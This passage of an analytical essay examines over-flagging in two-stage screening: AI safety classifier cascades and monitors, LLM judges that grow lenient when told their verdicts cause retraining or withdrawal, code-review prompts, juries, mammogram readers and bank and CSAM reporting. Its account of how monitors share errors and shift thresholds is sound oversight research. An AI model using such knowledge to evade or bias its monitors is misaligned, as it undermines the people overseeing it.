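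With a screener that uses almost no compute, the compute per exchange drops from 0.43 units to about 0.055, the same eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues give. Almost all of the remaining compute goes to review, so doubling the probe's flag rate would nearly double the total. That total is small, though. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

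The researchers compared four systems on production traffic. An "exchange classifier" is one that judges Claude's response together with the prompt.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

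The first stage of the first cascade flagged about 10% of traffic, but the cascade as a whole refused almost exactly as much traffic as the single exchange classifier did, so the over-flagging hardly affected users.

The table also shows that staging doesn't explain the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, which Anthropic correctly describes as an 87% drop. When the researchers rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the systems with a single exchange classifier and with the first cascade both had lower refusal rates than the final system. Staging clearly reduced compute, but newer models and other engineering changes also contributed. Updating the exchange classifier cut its compute by a factor of three before the researchers added a screener.

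It is harder to tell whether the screener let more harm through. Paid testers found two serious weaknesses in the single-exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts, and five in the first cascade in 569,000. Both rates are just under 0.009 per thousand attempts, but with so few findings, one system's true rate could easily be twice the other's. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts.

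### One number with two names

Cunningham and colleagues call the same 0.05% figure a "flag rate" in their deployment results and a "refusal rate" in their abstract and their comparison of systems. Elsewhere in the paper, a first-stage flag means only that an exchange goes on to the second stage.

The new first stage flags 5.5% of exchanges, so the reviewer receives 55,000 of every million. A reader who mistook the final refusal rate of 0.05% for the first stage's flag rate would put that number at 500, and might also conclude that the screener is extremely selective and must therefore miss a lot. The 0.38% from 2025 was also a final refusal rate, so the comparable new figure is 0.05%. Comparing it with 5.5% would wrongly suggest that the classifiers now flag 14 times as often.

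The paper's figure is the refusal rate across all production traffic, including harmful queries, so it is not a false positive rate, although Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. If 200 of the 500 refusals per million were correct, the false positive rate would be 0.03% rather than 0.05%. That difference is a tiny share of traffic, but it would mean that 40% of the refusals were correct, whereas Anthropic's description implies that none were.

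### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's first stage over-flags in a different way, by flagging a whole topic. In its system card for GPT-5, a safety report on the model, OpenAI gives separate results for the two tiers of its biology monitor. The first tier is a topic classifier that is meant to flag every conversation about biology, dangerous or not. The second is a reasoning model that checks for content that could help someone make a weapon, which can then be blocked.

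| | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | biology or not | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | dangerous or ordinary biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI says it favoured recall over precision in both tiers. The figures come from tests for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, which used the same monitors.

The 73.7% counts a flag as correct whenever the conversation is about biology, so it isn't directly comparable to the much lower flag precision of the first stages discussed so far. A flag on a student's question about cell division counts as correct, even though it is a false alarm for the system as a whole. If one biology conversation in a thousand were dangerous, and the classifier were no more likely to flag those than other biology conversations, only about 0.07% of its flags would be on dangerous conversations.

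Multiplying the two recalls gives 80%, close to the 83% of overeager actions that auto mode catches. But OpenAI may catch more or less than 80% of dangerous content. The 96.0% recall was measured on all biology conversations, and someone seeking a weapon may disguise the topic. The 83.8% recall was measured on deliberately hard cases, including successful attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

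Flag inflation is hard even to define for a topic classifier such as OpenAI's biology classifier, which makes sense only with a second stage. OpenAI would never make its flags final, because that would mean refusing every conversation about biology. The flag rate depends mostly on how often people discuss biology, so it could rise just because the university term has started.

OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity, with a topic classifier followed by a reasoning monitor. OpenAI also looks more closely at accounts that accumulate enough classifier flags, sometimes with human review. Over-flagging is harmless only if a flag has no further consequences once the monitor clears it. If cleared topic flags counted towards an account's total, biology teachers and security engineers would accumulate them fastest.

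OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a first tier that flags even more broadly. It combines an updated topic classifier with classifiers that read the model's activations, and a conversation goes to the reasoning monitor if any one of them flags it. For example, if two such classifiers each catch 95% of relevant conversations and flag 6% of the rest, and their errors are independent, together they catch 99.75% of relevant conversations and flag 11.6% of the rest. The first tier therefore misses fewer relevant conversations but sends more irrelevant ones to the reasoning monitor, which has to filter them out.

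For some higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers also pause Astra's answer partway through while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the answer resumes. A false alarm at the first stage then delays the user only briefly, so OpenAI can tolerate many of them.

The Astra card reports the performance of the whole monitoring system, not of each tier. The combined figure is the right one for judging how much harm gets through, but it doesn't show how much the first tier over-flags. SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. These results include the model's own refusals, so they can't be attributed to the monitors alone.

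### Do two stages built on one model share their errors?

Both stages of auto mode are the same model reading the same text, which seems to be exactly the arrangement that *Agentic Security* warns against. The survey's authors argue that two prompts to one model amount to a single detector with extra delay. Their argument uses likelihood ratios. A stage's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate, or how many times more often it flags a harmful item than a benign one. If the stages err independently, the ratios multiply:

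odds that an upheld flag is correct = base odds × (s1 / f1) × (s2 / f2)

Here s1 and f1 are the screener's sensitivity and false positive rate, and s2 and f2 are the reviewer's. To represent shared errors, the survey adds a mixing parameter, ρ, for how often the reviewer behaves like the screener on items the screener got wrong. As ρ rises, the reviewer's likelihood ratio falls, and at ρ = 1 it is 1, so the review adds no information.

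The survey doesn't give a formula for values in between. A simple one with the right endpoints assumes that the reviewer copies the screener's verdict on a share ρ of all flags and judges the rest independently:

reviewer's likelihood ratio = (ρ + (1 − ρ) × s2) / (ρ + (1 − ρ) × f2)

In the survey's worked example, the reviewer's ratio is 0.85 / 0.10, or 8.5, when it copies none of the screener's verdicts. The ratio falls to about 4.6 if it copies 10% of them and to 1.7 if it copies 50%. In the same three cases, the precision of the whole cascade is 57%, 42% and 21%, compared with 14% for the screener alone. Even a little copying lowers both measures a lot, because a good reviewer otherwise upholds so few benign flags.

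Auto mode's results don't fit the strong version of this objection. If stage two had copied stage one, it would have upheld all of the roughly 850 flags on real calls, but it upheld about 40. Even if all 40 were copied errors, ρ would be at most 4.7% under the formula above. For overeager actions, stage one's likelihood ratio is 0.934 / 0.085, or 11, and stage two's is 0.889 / 0.047, or about 19. So the second prompt to the same model discriminated better than the first, even on cases the first had flagged. The survey's own curves are predictions from its model, not measurements.

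A plausible explanation is that many of stage one's false alarms come from its prompt rather than from misunderstanding the action. The prompt tells the model to block when in doubt and gives it no room to resolve the doubt. In stage two, the same model can reason and isn't pushed towards blocking, so it can clear actions it had little reason to think were harmful. If so, inflated flags are the easiest for a similar reviewer to remove. Running stage two without reasoning would help test this by showing how many flags it clears when only the instruction changes.

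A second stage can remove 95% of the first stage's false alarms even when the two stages' errors are strongly correlated. Suppose stage two, run on all 10,000 real calls, would have wrongly blocked 50 of them, the 40 it upheld plus 10 that stage one had passed. Four-fifths of its errors would then fall among the 8.5% of calls that stage one flagged. Measuring each stage separately and multiplying the rates would predict a pipeline false positive rate of 0.085 × 0.005, or about 0.04%, a tenth of the actual 0.4%.

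The two stages of auto mode share some errors because neither receives Claude's own comments or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes this text so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, neither stage can determine whether Claude looked the job up or made it up, and stage two can't recover that information through reasoning. Anthropic tried putting the removed text back, and the classifier did worse on the overeager cases.

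In softening-only review, errors shared by the screener and the reviewer cause more benign items to be wrongly stopped. Suppose each stage catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. If their errors are independent, the pipeline catches 81% of harmful items and wrongly stops 0.25% of benign ones. If their errors are identical, it catches 90% of harmful items but wrongly stops 5% of benign ones. Overlap between the stages' misses helps, because the reviewer then releases fewer of the harmful items the screener caught. An operator therefore benefits from a reviewer that clears the benign items the screener flags because they look dangerous.

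*Agentic Security* recommends making the reviewer different in some way that matters, such as by using a different developer's model, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule. The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a different kind of evidence, since the probe reads activations and the second-stage classifier reads text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a text classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers.

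But they measured the correlation on attempted attacks, not on benign traffic, so it doesn't show how well a text classifier would clear the probe's false alarms. This matters because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. In their final system, the probe also influences the review, since the verdict on an escalated exchange is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). If the cut-off were even odds, an exchange with an 88% chance of harm according to the probe would be released only if the classifier's estimate were below about 8%.

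OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, to "decorrelate" the safeguards. The monitor can block an answer that the model failed to refuse, so harm gets through only if both miss it, and independent misses make that less likely. The same independence between a screener and a reviewer that can only soften the screener's flags would increase the number of harmful items released, because a mistake by either one could release an item.

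## Whether screeners flag more when they know a reviewer will check

An engineer who adds a reviewer can lower the screener's threshold, as Anthropic did in its cascades. Even if the threshold stays the same, flags might rise if the screener takes the reviewer into account. A person can do this, and a language model might if its prompt describes the pipeline, but a linear probe can't because it only turns activations into a score.

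The evidence for this second effect is weak. Language models change their verdicts when a prompt describes the consequences of those verdicts, but not always in the expected direction. No published experiment appears to have isolated how knowing about later review affects an AI safety screener.

### Willingness to flag and ability to tell items apart

A screener's false alarms can rise because it has become worse at telling harmful items from benign ones, or because it has become more willing to flag. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every item produces some level of suspicion, that the levels for benign and harmful items follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the screener flags anything above a cut-off. With H for sensitivity and F for the false positive rate, its two measures are

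d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The distance between the centres of the two curves, d′, measures the screener's ability. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is positive when the screener is biased against flagging and negative when the screener is biased towards it.

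| Running example | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 0.74 |
| Screener in the pipeline | 95% | 6% | 3.20 | −0.05 |

Ability hardly changes while c falls by 0.79, so the shift is almost entirely in willingness to flag. The figures don't show what caused it, because H and F could be the same whether an engineer changed a setting or the screener responded to learning about a reviewer. Separating these causes requires a test that keeps the settings and items fixed and changes only whether the screener knows a reviewer will check.

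The difference matters because the two effects can add up. Suppose the engineer has chosen the lower threshold, and a colleague then adds a line about the reviewer to the screener's prompt, which lowers c by another 0.3. Sensitivity rises to 97.4% and the false positive rate to 10.5%. The screener now flags about 10,650 items instead of 6,178, and only five of the extra flags are on harmful items. With the same costs as before, the total rises from 1,003 to about 1,229, because the threshold and the change in the screener's behavior both account for the same reviewer. The engineer can avoid this by measuring the error rates with the final prompt in place before setting the threshold.

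### Code-review prompts that mention a later filter

*Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's guide for developers, warns about code review prompts that tell the model to be conservative or to report only serious issues. Opus 4.8 may follow these instructions more faithfully than earlier models did. It may investigate the code just as thoroughly and find a bug, then leave it out of the report because it falls below the stated bar. Precision usually rises and measured recall can fall, even though the model has become better at finding bugs. In signal detection terms, a rise in the criterion (c) has hidden an improvement in sensitivity (d′).

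Anthropic suggests telling the model to report every issue, including uncertain and minor ones, and not to filter for importance or confidence because "a separate verification step will do that". It also suggests requesting a confidence level and severity estimate for each finding so that a later filter can rank them. Anthropic says developers can use this prompt even without a second step.

That last piece of advice implies that mentioning a reviewer is useful whether or not the reviewer exists. But the suggested prompt combines an instruction to report everything with a statement that something else will filter the reports. A model that follows instructions literally would report more given the instruction alone. Auto mode's instruction to err on the side of blocking raises the same difficulty. The guide gives no figures for either part of the suggested prompt.

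Anthropic's own review product has a similar structure. According to the *Code Review* documentation, several agents each look for a different class of bug, and a verification step then checks their candidates against how the code actually behaves. Customers can add a file of review instructions, which goes into every agent's prompt. One suggested instruction for low-priority folders is to report "only if near-certain and severe". Since the agents that look for bugs also receive this instruction, it could suppress real findings before the verification step can check them.

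CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared Opus 4.8 with its existing mix of models on 100 open-source code changes (Flores and Vijay, 2026). Opus 4.8 produced 29 critical findings and 81 major ones, compared with 35 and 119 for the existing mix. Flores and Vijay's "working explanation" is that Opus 4.8 follows conservative prompts literally, and they recommend removing conservative language from the prompts and filtering the findings afterwards.

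This is a vendor's conjecture about its own test, which compared models, not prompts. The drop in critical findings is small enough to be due to chance. Minor findings and nitpicks also both roughly doubled, which fits the explanation poorly, since a model that followed "only report high-severity issues" literally should have cut those first. Opus 4.8 may instead have graded some of the same bugs as less severe. Running it on the same 100 changes with and without the conservative language would settle the question, but Flores and Vijay give no figures for that comparison.

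### Telling model judges what their verdicts will cause

Several research groups have varied what they tell a model judge about its situation while keeping the judged material the same. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models label the same 1,520 AI responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for 18,240 judgments. One prompt gave no context. The other three each added one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

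A judge that weighed these consequences would treat a false alarm as more serious in the first two cases and a miss as more serious in the third, so it should give fewer "unsafe" verdicts when told about retraining or withdrawal and more when told about deployment. On average, the judges gave slightly fewer in all three cases. The largest drop on the two safety benchmarks was in the deployment condition, where one judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on subtly harmful responses fell from 33.1% to 23.3%.

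The average effect is smaller than the headline figures. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two safety benchmarks, but averaging the results in their detailed tables gives drops of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. The drop is about 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard. The paper also counts 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, which includes those with no change. In the detailed tables, the rate of "unsafe" verdicts fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Falls still clearly outnumber rises, but the comparisons share items and baselines, so they aren't 72 independent tests.

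Where a judge's verdicts did shift, its threshold for flagging seems to have changed more than its ability to tell unsafe responses from safe ones. When Qwen2.5-72B was told that low scores would lead to retraining, it labelled 94.7% of HarmBench's overtly harmful responses unsafe, down from 96.0%, and 7.3% of the safe ones, down from 10.0%. Its sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 3.0 while its threshold (c) rose from −0.23 to −0.08. However, the net change was only six verdicts out of 300.

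The experiment also can't show that the consequences caused the shift. The baseline prompt had no extra sentence, so the judges may have reacted to any added text about a safety evaluation. The deployment result makes this more plausible, since the deployment sentence should have pushed them the other way.

If the shift is real, an operator may not be able to detect it by reading the judge's reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 reasoning traces from one judge for words that would show awareness of the consequences and found none. But the search itself may have failed, because the list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which one would expect to turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful content.

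### When flags lead to repairs

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, controlled for added text more carefully. They had three models check step-by-step solutions to maths problems, keeping the task byte-for-byte identical across conditions. In one condition, the model had already checked a different solution and responded to a request to repair it earlier in the conversation. In a control condition, the conversation instead contained an unrelated exchange of about the same length.

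With no earlier exchange, the three models wrongly reported errors in about 19%, 23% and 69% of correct solutions. Their false alarm rates were 4.0, 3.6 and 8.8 percentage points lower after a check-and-repair episode than after an unrelated exchange. The researchers repeated this comparison with five wordings of the instructions, and false alarms fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording.

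The criterion moved in all 15 combinations too, and the change remained statistically significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no significant change in d′, but their test for it was half as sensitive, so they could have missed a small one. The shift was probably an improvement here, since 82% of the 50 false alarms checked by hand were simply wrong. But they warn that anyone who looks only at flagged items will mistake this kind of shift for better judgment.

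So checkers don't always flag more when they know that something happens after a flag. This may be because a reviewer can cancel a false flag, whereas a repairer wastes work on something that was already correct and may damage it. A checker therefore has reason to flag less when it expects a repair than when it expects a review. However, Mazaheri and Mazaheri don't claim that their models reasoned this way. Different parts of the episode produced the drop in different models, and they name no single mechanism.

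On one of the three models, an instruction to be lenient lowered false alarms by 1.8 points, which might have been chance, while an example of a past episode in the model's context lowered them by 3.6 points. Such examples may therefore affect a model's threshold for flagging more than a direct instruction does. An operator who tests only the written instructions could miss the larger effect.

Other experiments have pushed judges towards particular verdicts, and pressure to flag often had more effect than pressure to pass. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), models reviewing content for safety saw messages from peers who disagreed with them. They adopted a peer's "flag" verdict 75.3% of the time and a peer's "safe" verdict only 16.8%, though the two figures come from different mixes of items. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied judges of AI agents'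 work and found that, on four of five datasets, telling them the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than telling them it had succeeded.

These studies conflict with Gupta and colleagues' results on the direction of the effect, but they changed a different variable. A judge has reason to update its verdict when it is told the right answer, whereas being told what will happen to the verdict gives it no information about the item.

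Susceptibility also varies greatly between models, so a result from one screener is weak evidence about another. In the safety-panel experiment, the gap between the two kinds of push was 98 points for Mistral-7B, while Qwen2.5-32B hardly moved either way. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that a prompt telling the judge to be strict lowered one model's accuracy by about 12%, and a lenient prompt lowered another's by about 10%. The accuracy of the two best judges varied by less than 1% across six such personas.

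### Jurors who know about the appeal

American death-penalty juries can face a close equivalent of softening-only review. In Mississippi, the state supreme court automatically reviewed every death sentence, while jurors could assume that no appeal would turn a life sentence into a death sentence. At Bobby Caldwell's murder trial, the prosecutor told the jurors that their decision wasn't final because the court would review it. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated his death sentence, partly because it feared that such statements bias jurors towards a death sentence.

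One of the justices' reasons also applies to flag inflation. If jurors understand that a court will review only a death sentence, they can pass the decision to someone else only by returning one. The justices also worried that jurors who wanted to express strong disapproval might feel freer to make a mistake that a court could correct, and that reluctant jurors might give in to the others because there would be an appeal.

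The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that the appeal was a weaker check than jurors might think. Appeals courts usually presume that the sentence is correct, and they can't judge from a written record whether the defendant deserves mercy. The equivalent in a safety pipeline is a reviewer who upholds most flags on benign content, which gives the screener little justification for flagging more.

The justices cited no data on how jurors decide. Hoffmann's *Where's the Buck?* (1995) drew on interviews with jurors in Indiana death-penalty cases, many of whom had tried to avoid feeling personally responsible for the sentence. *The Capital Jury Project*, an overview of the multi-state study that produced the interviews, also reports that many jurors were unwilling to accept primary responsibility for the punishment.

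But Hoffmann acknowledges that the interviews don't show how this affected the sentences. On most juries, one to four members seemed more troubled by the responsibility than the rest. These jurors didn't always favour a life sentence, so their discomfort could push a jury in either direction. A mock trial in which the judge told only some of the jurors about the appeal would test the Court's reasoning more directly than interviews after real trials.

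### First readers of mammograms

Breast screening in England provides far more data, though with a different kind of review. Two readers examine every woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group arbitrates. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed 1,119,191 women's results in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021). First readers recommended recall for 5.26% of the women and second readers for 5.03%. After arbitration, the recall recommendation rate was 4.09%.

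*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* reports a similar gap among 401,682 women screened in the same period. First readers recalled 9.57% of women at their first screening and second readers 8.86%. At later screenings, the rates were 3.90% and 3.61%.

First readers do flag slightly more, but a signal detection analysis suggests a reason other than reliance on the later check. The table uses Cooper and colleagues' figures for the 382,490 women whose second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision. The programme found cancer in 3,355 of them.

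| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recommended for recall | 19,456 | 18,103 |
| Share of the detected cancers | 91.4% | 96.2% |
| Share of the other women | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| d′ | 3.08 | 3.53 |
| c | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Second readers recalled fewer women than first readers but caught more of the cancers. The first readers' extra recalls therefore seem to reflect lower accuracy, perhaps because less accurate readers tend to read first. First readers were slightly less willing to recall than second readers, as measured by c. These rates leave out cancers that the programme missed, so the true sensitivities are lower.

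The comparison is a weak test of flag inflation. The second reader examines every case, including women the first reader cleared, and so can catch the first reader's misses. The comparison also lacks a group of first readers whose decisions were final.

Cooper and colleagues found one difference that might reflect first readers' knowledge of the review. First readers choose whether the second reader will see their decision, and they recalled 5.35% of women when the second reader could see it and 5.09% when not. The researchers attribute at least part of this to differences between screening centres. The first readers' c was almost the same in both cases (0.18 and 0.17), so there is no sign that their willingness to recall women changed.

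A better comparison would follow the same reader in different roles. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, did this with 83,265 Scottish cases. For four of the ten readers they could test, agreement with the same partners differed between reading first and reading second. But a reader's agreement with a partner can change even if that reader recalls women just as readily.

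Some hospitals use something close to a review that can only soften the first readers' decisions. At Royal United Hospitals Bath, a weekly meeting discusses breast-screening recalls even when both readers agreed on them. An audit by Frost and colleagues in the *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting* (2022) reports that the meeting cleared 183 of 395 patients, or 46%. Comparing readers' recall rates before and after a hospital introduced such a meeting would help show whether they recall more patients when they expect a review, but the audit covers only a period when the meeting was already running.

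### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The missing experiment is simple to run on a language model. The same screener would judge the same items under four versions of its prompt that differ only in their description of later review.

| Version | Statement to the screener |
|---|---|
| Final | Your flag is final, and nobody will check any item after you. |
| Softening-only | A reviewer will check the items you flag and can clear them. Nobody will check the rest. |
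| Two-way | A reviewer will check every item and can clear your flags or add new ones. |
| Silent | Nothing about later review. |

Comparing the softening-only version with the final one shows the effect of knowing about the reviewer. If the screener flags more under softening-only review but not under two-way review, it is responding to the asymmetry, which makes its misses permanent. If it flags more under both, the mention of any later check is enough. The silent version shows which arrangement the screener's ordinary behaviour most resembles.

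None of the statements should tell the screener to be cautious or thorough, since that would repeat the ambiguity in the code-review prompts. They should be similar in length and go in the system prompt, one of the two positions where *Grounded but Not Immune* found that added cues had the most effect. Each should have about five wordings, because *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 25 model judges, found that rewording a request is enough to change verdicts. It recommends comparing any change with how often the judge disagrees with itself on an identical prompt. The silent version has no statement to reword, so running it five times provides that comparison.

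The main measure is the difference in c between versions, with d′ as a check that ability hasn't changed. The researchers should also estimate flag inflation by applying the measured H and F to a realistic base rate. Raw flag counts aren't suitable for this because a test set needs far more harmful items than real traffic contains. For example, H might be 80% and F 20% under the final version, and both might rise by a little under three points under softening-only review, a change of 0.1 in c. Inflation would then be 1.06 in a test set that was half harmful, but about 1.15 at the running example's base rate of 0.2%.

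To have a 90% chance of detecting a shift of that size, with a 5% risk of a false positive split between the two main comparisons, researchers would need about 2,500 harmful and 2,500 benign items per version if each version used different items. Using the same items for every version removes much of the noise. If the verdicts on an item under two versions have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,300 items of each kind are enough. Using 1,500 of each would leave some margin, and is ten times the 150 responses in a typical cell of Gupta and colleagues' experiment. Running all 3,000 items five times under each of four versions takes 60,000 judgments, which is affordable with a cheap screener.

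A study of human screeners needs a different design, because someone who read all four statements would guess its purpose. Each person should receive one statement at random and judge the same items as everyone else. People differ in how readily they flag, so the number of people matters more than the number of items. If their measured values of c have a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting a shift of 0.2 would take about 100 people per statement, or 400 in total.

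## Over-reporting under one-sided penalties and its effect on reviewers

Punishing misses but not released flags can make a screener over-flag even if it doesn't know that a reviewer exists. For example, a bank may be fined millions of dollars for failing to report a money launderer, while reporting an innocent customer takes a few hours of paperwork at most. Its compliance staff will sensibly report anything doubtful.

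### Training on misses alone

A model trained on one-sided feedback drifts the same way. Take a logistic model, which adds up weighted features of an item, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability of harm. In standard training, each example changes the constant by

change = learning rate × (label − estimated probability)

where the label is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one. A missed item that the model rated at 3% raises the constant by 0.97 times the learning rate. A released flag that it rated at 10% would lower the constant by 0.10 times the learning rate. Suppose the operator feeds back the misses, because users complain about them, but not the releases. Every change is then upwards, and the model's estimates rise for all items until the complaints stop.

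An operator might instead retrain the screener on its own past traffic, labelling upheld flags harmful and unflagged items benign, and discarding the released flags. In the running example, the reviewer upholds about 470 of the 6,178 flags, or 7.6%. Without the other 5,708, every training example above the threshold is labelled harmful, so the new model learns that anything resembling them is almost certainly harmful. Keeping the released flags as benign examples would prevent this. Only 19 of the 5,708 are harmful, so 99.7% of those labels would be right.

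### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

Economists have studied over-reporting most closely in banking. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) models a bank that watches for money laundering and a government that decides how hard to investigate each transaction. The bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it a high or low signal of suspicion, and can then pay to file a report. The government learns whether the bank filed, but not which signal it received. It fines the bank if it later prosecutes a transaction the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent one.

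To illustrate the model with made-up numbers, suppose 10% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is then high for 18% of transactions, and half of those are laundering. It is low for the other 82%, and 1 in 82 of those is laundering.

The model measures the government's effort on a transaction by the chance that the government discovers the truth. The cost rises with the square of the effort, so the best effort is proportional to the probability of laundering. If the two are equal and the bank reports only high signals, the government investigates reported transactions with 50% effort and the rest with 1.2% (1 in 82), and finds 45% of all laundering.

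When a transaction gives a low signal, there is a 1 in 82 chance that it is laundering and, if it is, a 1 in 82 chance that the government would find out. If the bank didn't report such transactions, it would pay a fine for about one in 6,700 of them. The bank therefore reports every transaction if the fine is more than about 6,700 times the cost of filing a report, and otherwise leaves low-signal transactions alone.

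Once the bank reports everything, its reports no longer help the government decide where to look. The government's best response is to put 10% effort into every transaction, which finds 10% of the laundering. The same average effort found 45% when the reports were informative. Takáts calls this loss of information "crying wolf".

Very low fines also fail, because the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. If monitoring costs as much as filing, the fine has to be at least about 1,080 times that cost for the bank to monitor. As fines increase from zero, the share of laundering that the government finds therefore rises from 10% to 45%, then falls back to 10%.

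The model has two surprising results. First, fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates all transactions harder, including unreported ones, which makes the same fine a bigger threat. If the harm rose by half, the highest safe fine would drop from about 6,700 to about 4,500 times the cost of filing a report. Second, when filing is cheap enough relative to monitoring, any fine high enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. With these numbers, that happens when monitoring costs more than 7.2 times as much as filing. Takáts warned that technology would probably lower the cost of filing, and software that files reports automatically brings it close to zero.

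In the model, the government investigates some unreported transactions, but in softening-only review the reviewer never sees unflagged items, so any penalty for a miss has to come from outside the pipeline, for example after a public incident. The complete loss of information depends on the reports being only yes or no.

Takáts found US data consistent with the model. Banks' suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, raised its fines for failing to file from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, but prosecutions had started to fall three years before its first such fine. A broader measure of fines rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, which fits the model, but prosecutors may also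 have moved to other kinds of case after the September 11 attacks.

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), however, found that Italian banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention, and that the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. Their paper, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used records from the Bank of Italy and the national anti-money-laundering authority. The findings don't refute Takáts, whose model also predicts that pressure helps at first. Italian banks may have been under too little pressure for reporting everything to be in their interest. But the findings do show that a rise in flags after a rise in penalties isn't enough to diagnose crying wolf.

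### Reports of child abuse material

A similar rule requires US technology companies to report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to police. América TeVé's *Medidas de compañías tecnológicas dificultan lucha contra extorsión sexual de adolescentes* points out that the law doesn't specify what companies must do to look for CSAM.

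According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports that year, all but about 170,000 from companies. NCMEC classed more than 18.8 million as referrals, which usually contain enough detail for police to act on, and more than 4.5 million as informational, which contain too little detail or concern images that many people have already reported. Referrals make up 88% of the stated total, or 81% of the two classes combined, which add up to more than that total. Both percentages are upper limits on the share police find useful, because a report can include a name and a location and still be wrong. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports as urgent, or about one in 400.

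The clearest case of over-reporting is Amazon's. In 2025, it scanned public web data for known CSAM before using the data to train AI models. Amazon (2026) told Senate Judiciary Committee Chair Charles Grassley that the scan had produced 1,098,047 reports. People at Amazon later reviewed the reports and confirmed 4,376. They judged the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) to be false positives, and Amazon retracted them.

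Amazon's stated motive for over-reporting fits the theory. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a spokesperson said that Amazon "intentionally" used "an over-inclusive threshold" and attributed the over-reporting to a wish not to miss anything. However, the screener was a tool that compared files with a database of known abuse images, not an AI classifier, and Amazon had set it to accept loose matches.

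The 99.6% release rate is close to the roughly 99% for the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, but the probe's false alarms never left the system. Amazon sent its false alarms to an outside organisation before having people check them. According to its transparency report, Amazon has people verify matches on its photo storage service before reporting them, which is safer. The training-data scan produced 98% of the company's 2025 reports but only 17% of the confirmed ones.

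According to The Washington Times (2026), NCMEC told Grassley that none of the reports from Amazon's AI division was actionable when police received it, because none included a suspect or a location. So even the 4,376 confirmed reports were of little use to police at first, and better precision wouldn't have changed that. The confirmed count may also be slightly low, since true cases were very rare among the files that Amazon's reviewers checked. If the reviewers missed one in ten true cases, they retracted about 490 correct reports.

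Police have complained about Meta too. *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that state officials described many of the company's tips as "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, testified that the company sometimes sent too many potentially useless tips because of federal reporting law. This fits the prediction of Takáts's model, but a company on trial has a reason to blame the law, and Meta is legally free to decide how sensitive its detection tools are. In a letter to Grassley, Meta argued that its high report count reflects its investment in detection rather than a worse problem on its apps.

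### Changes in law and changes in detection

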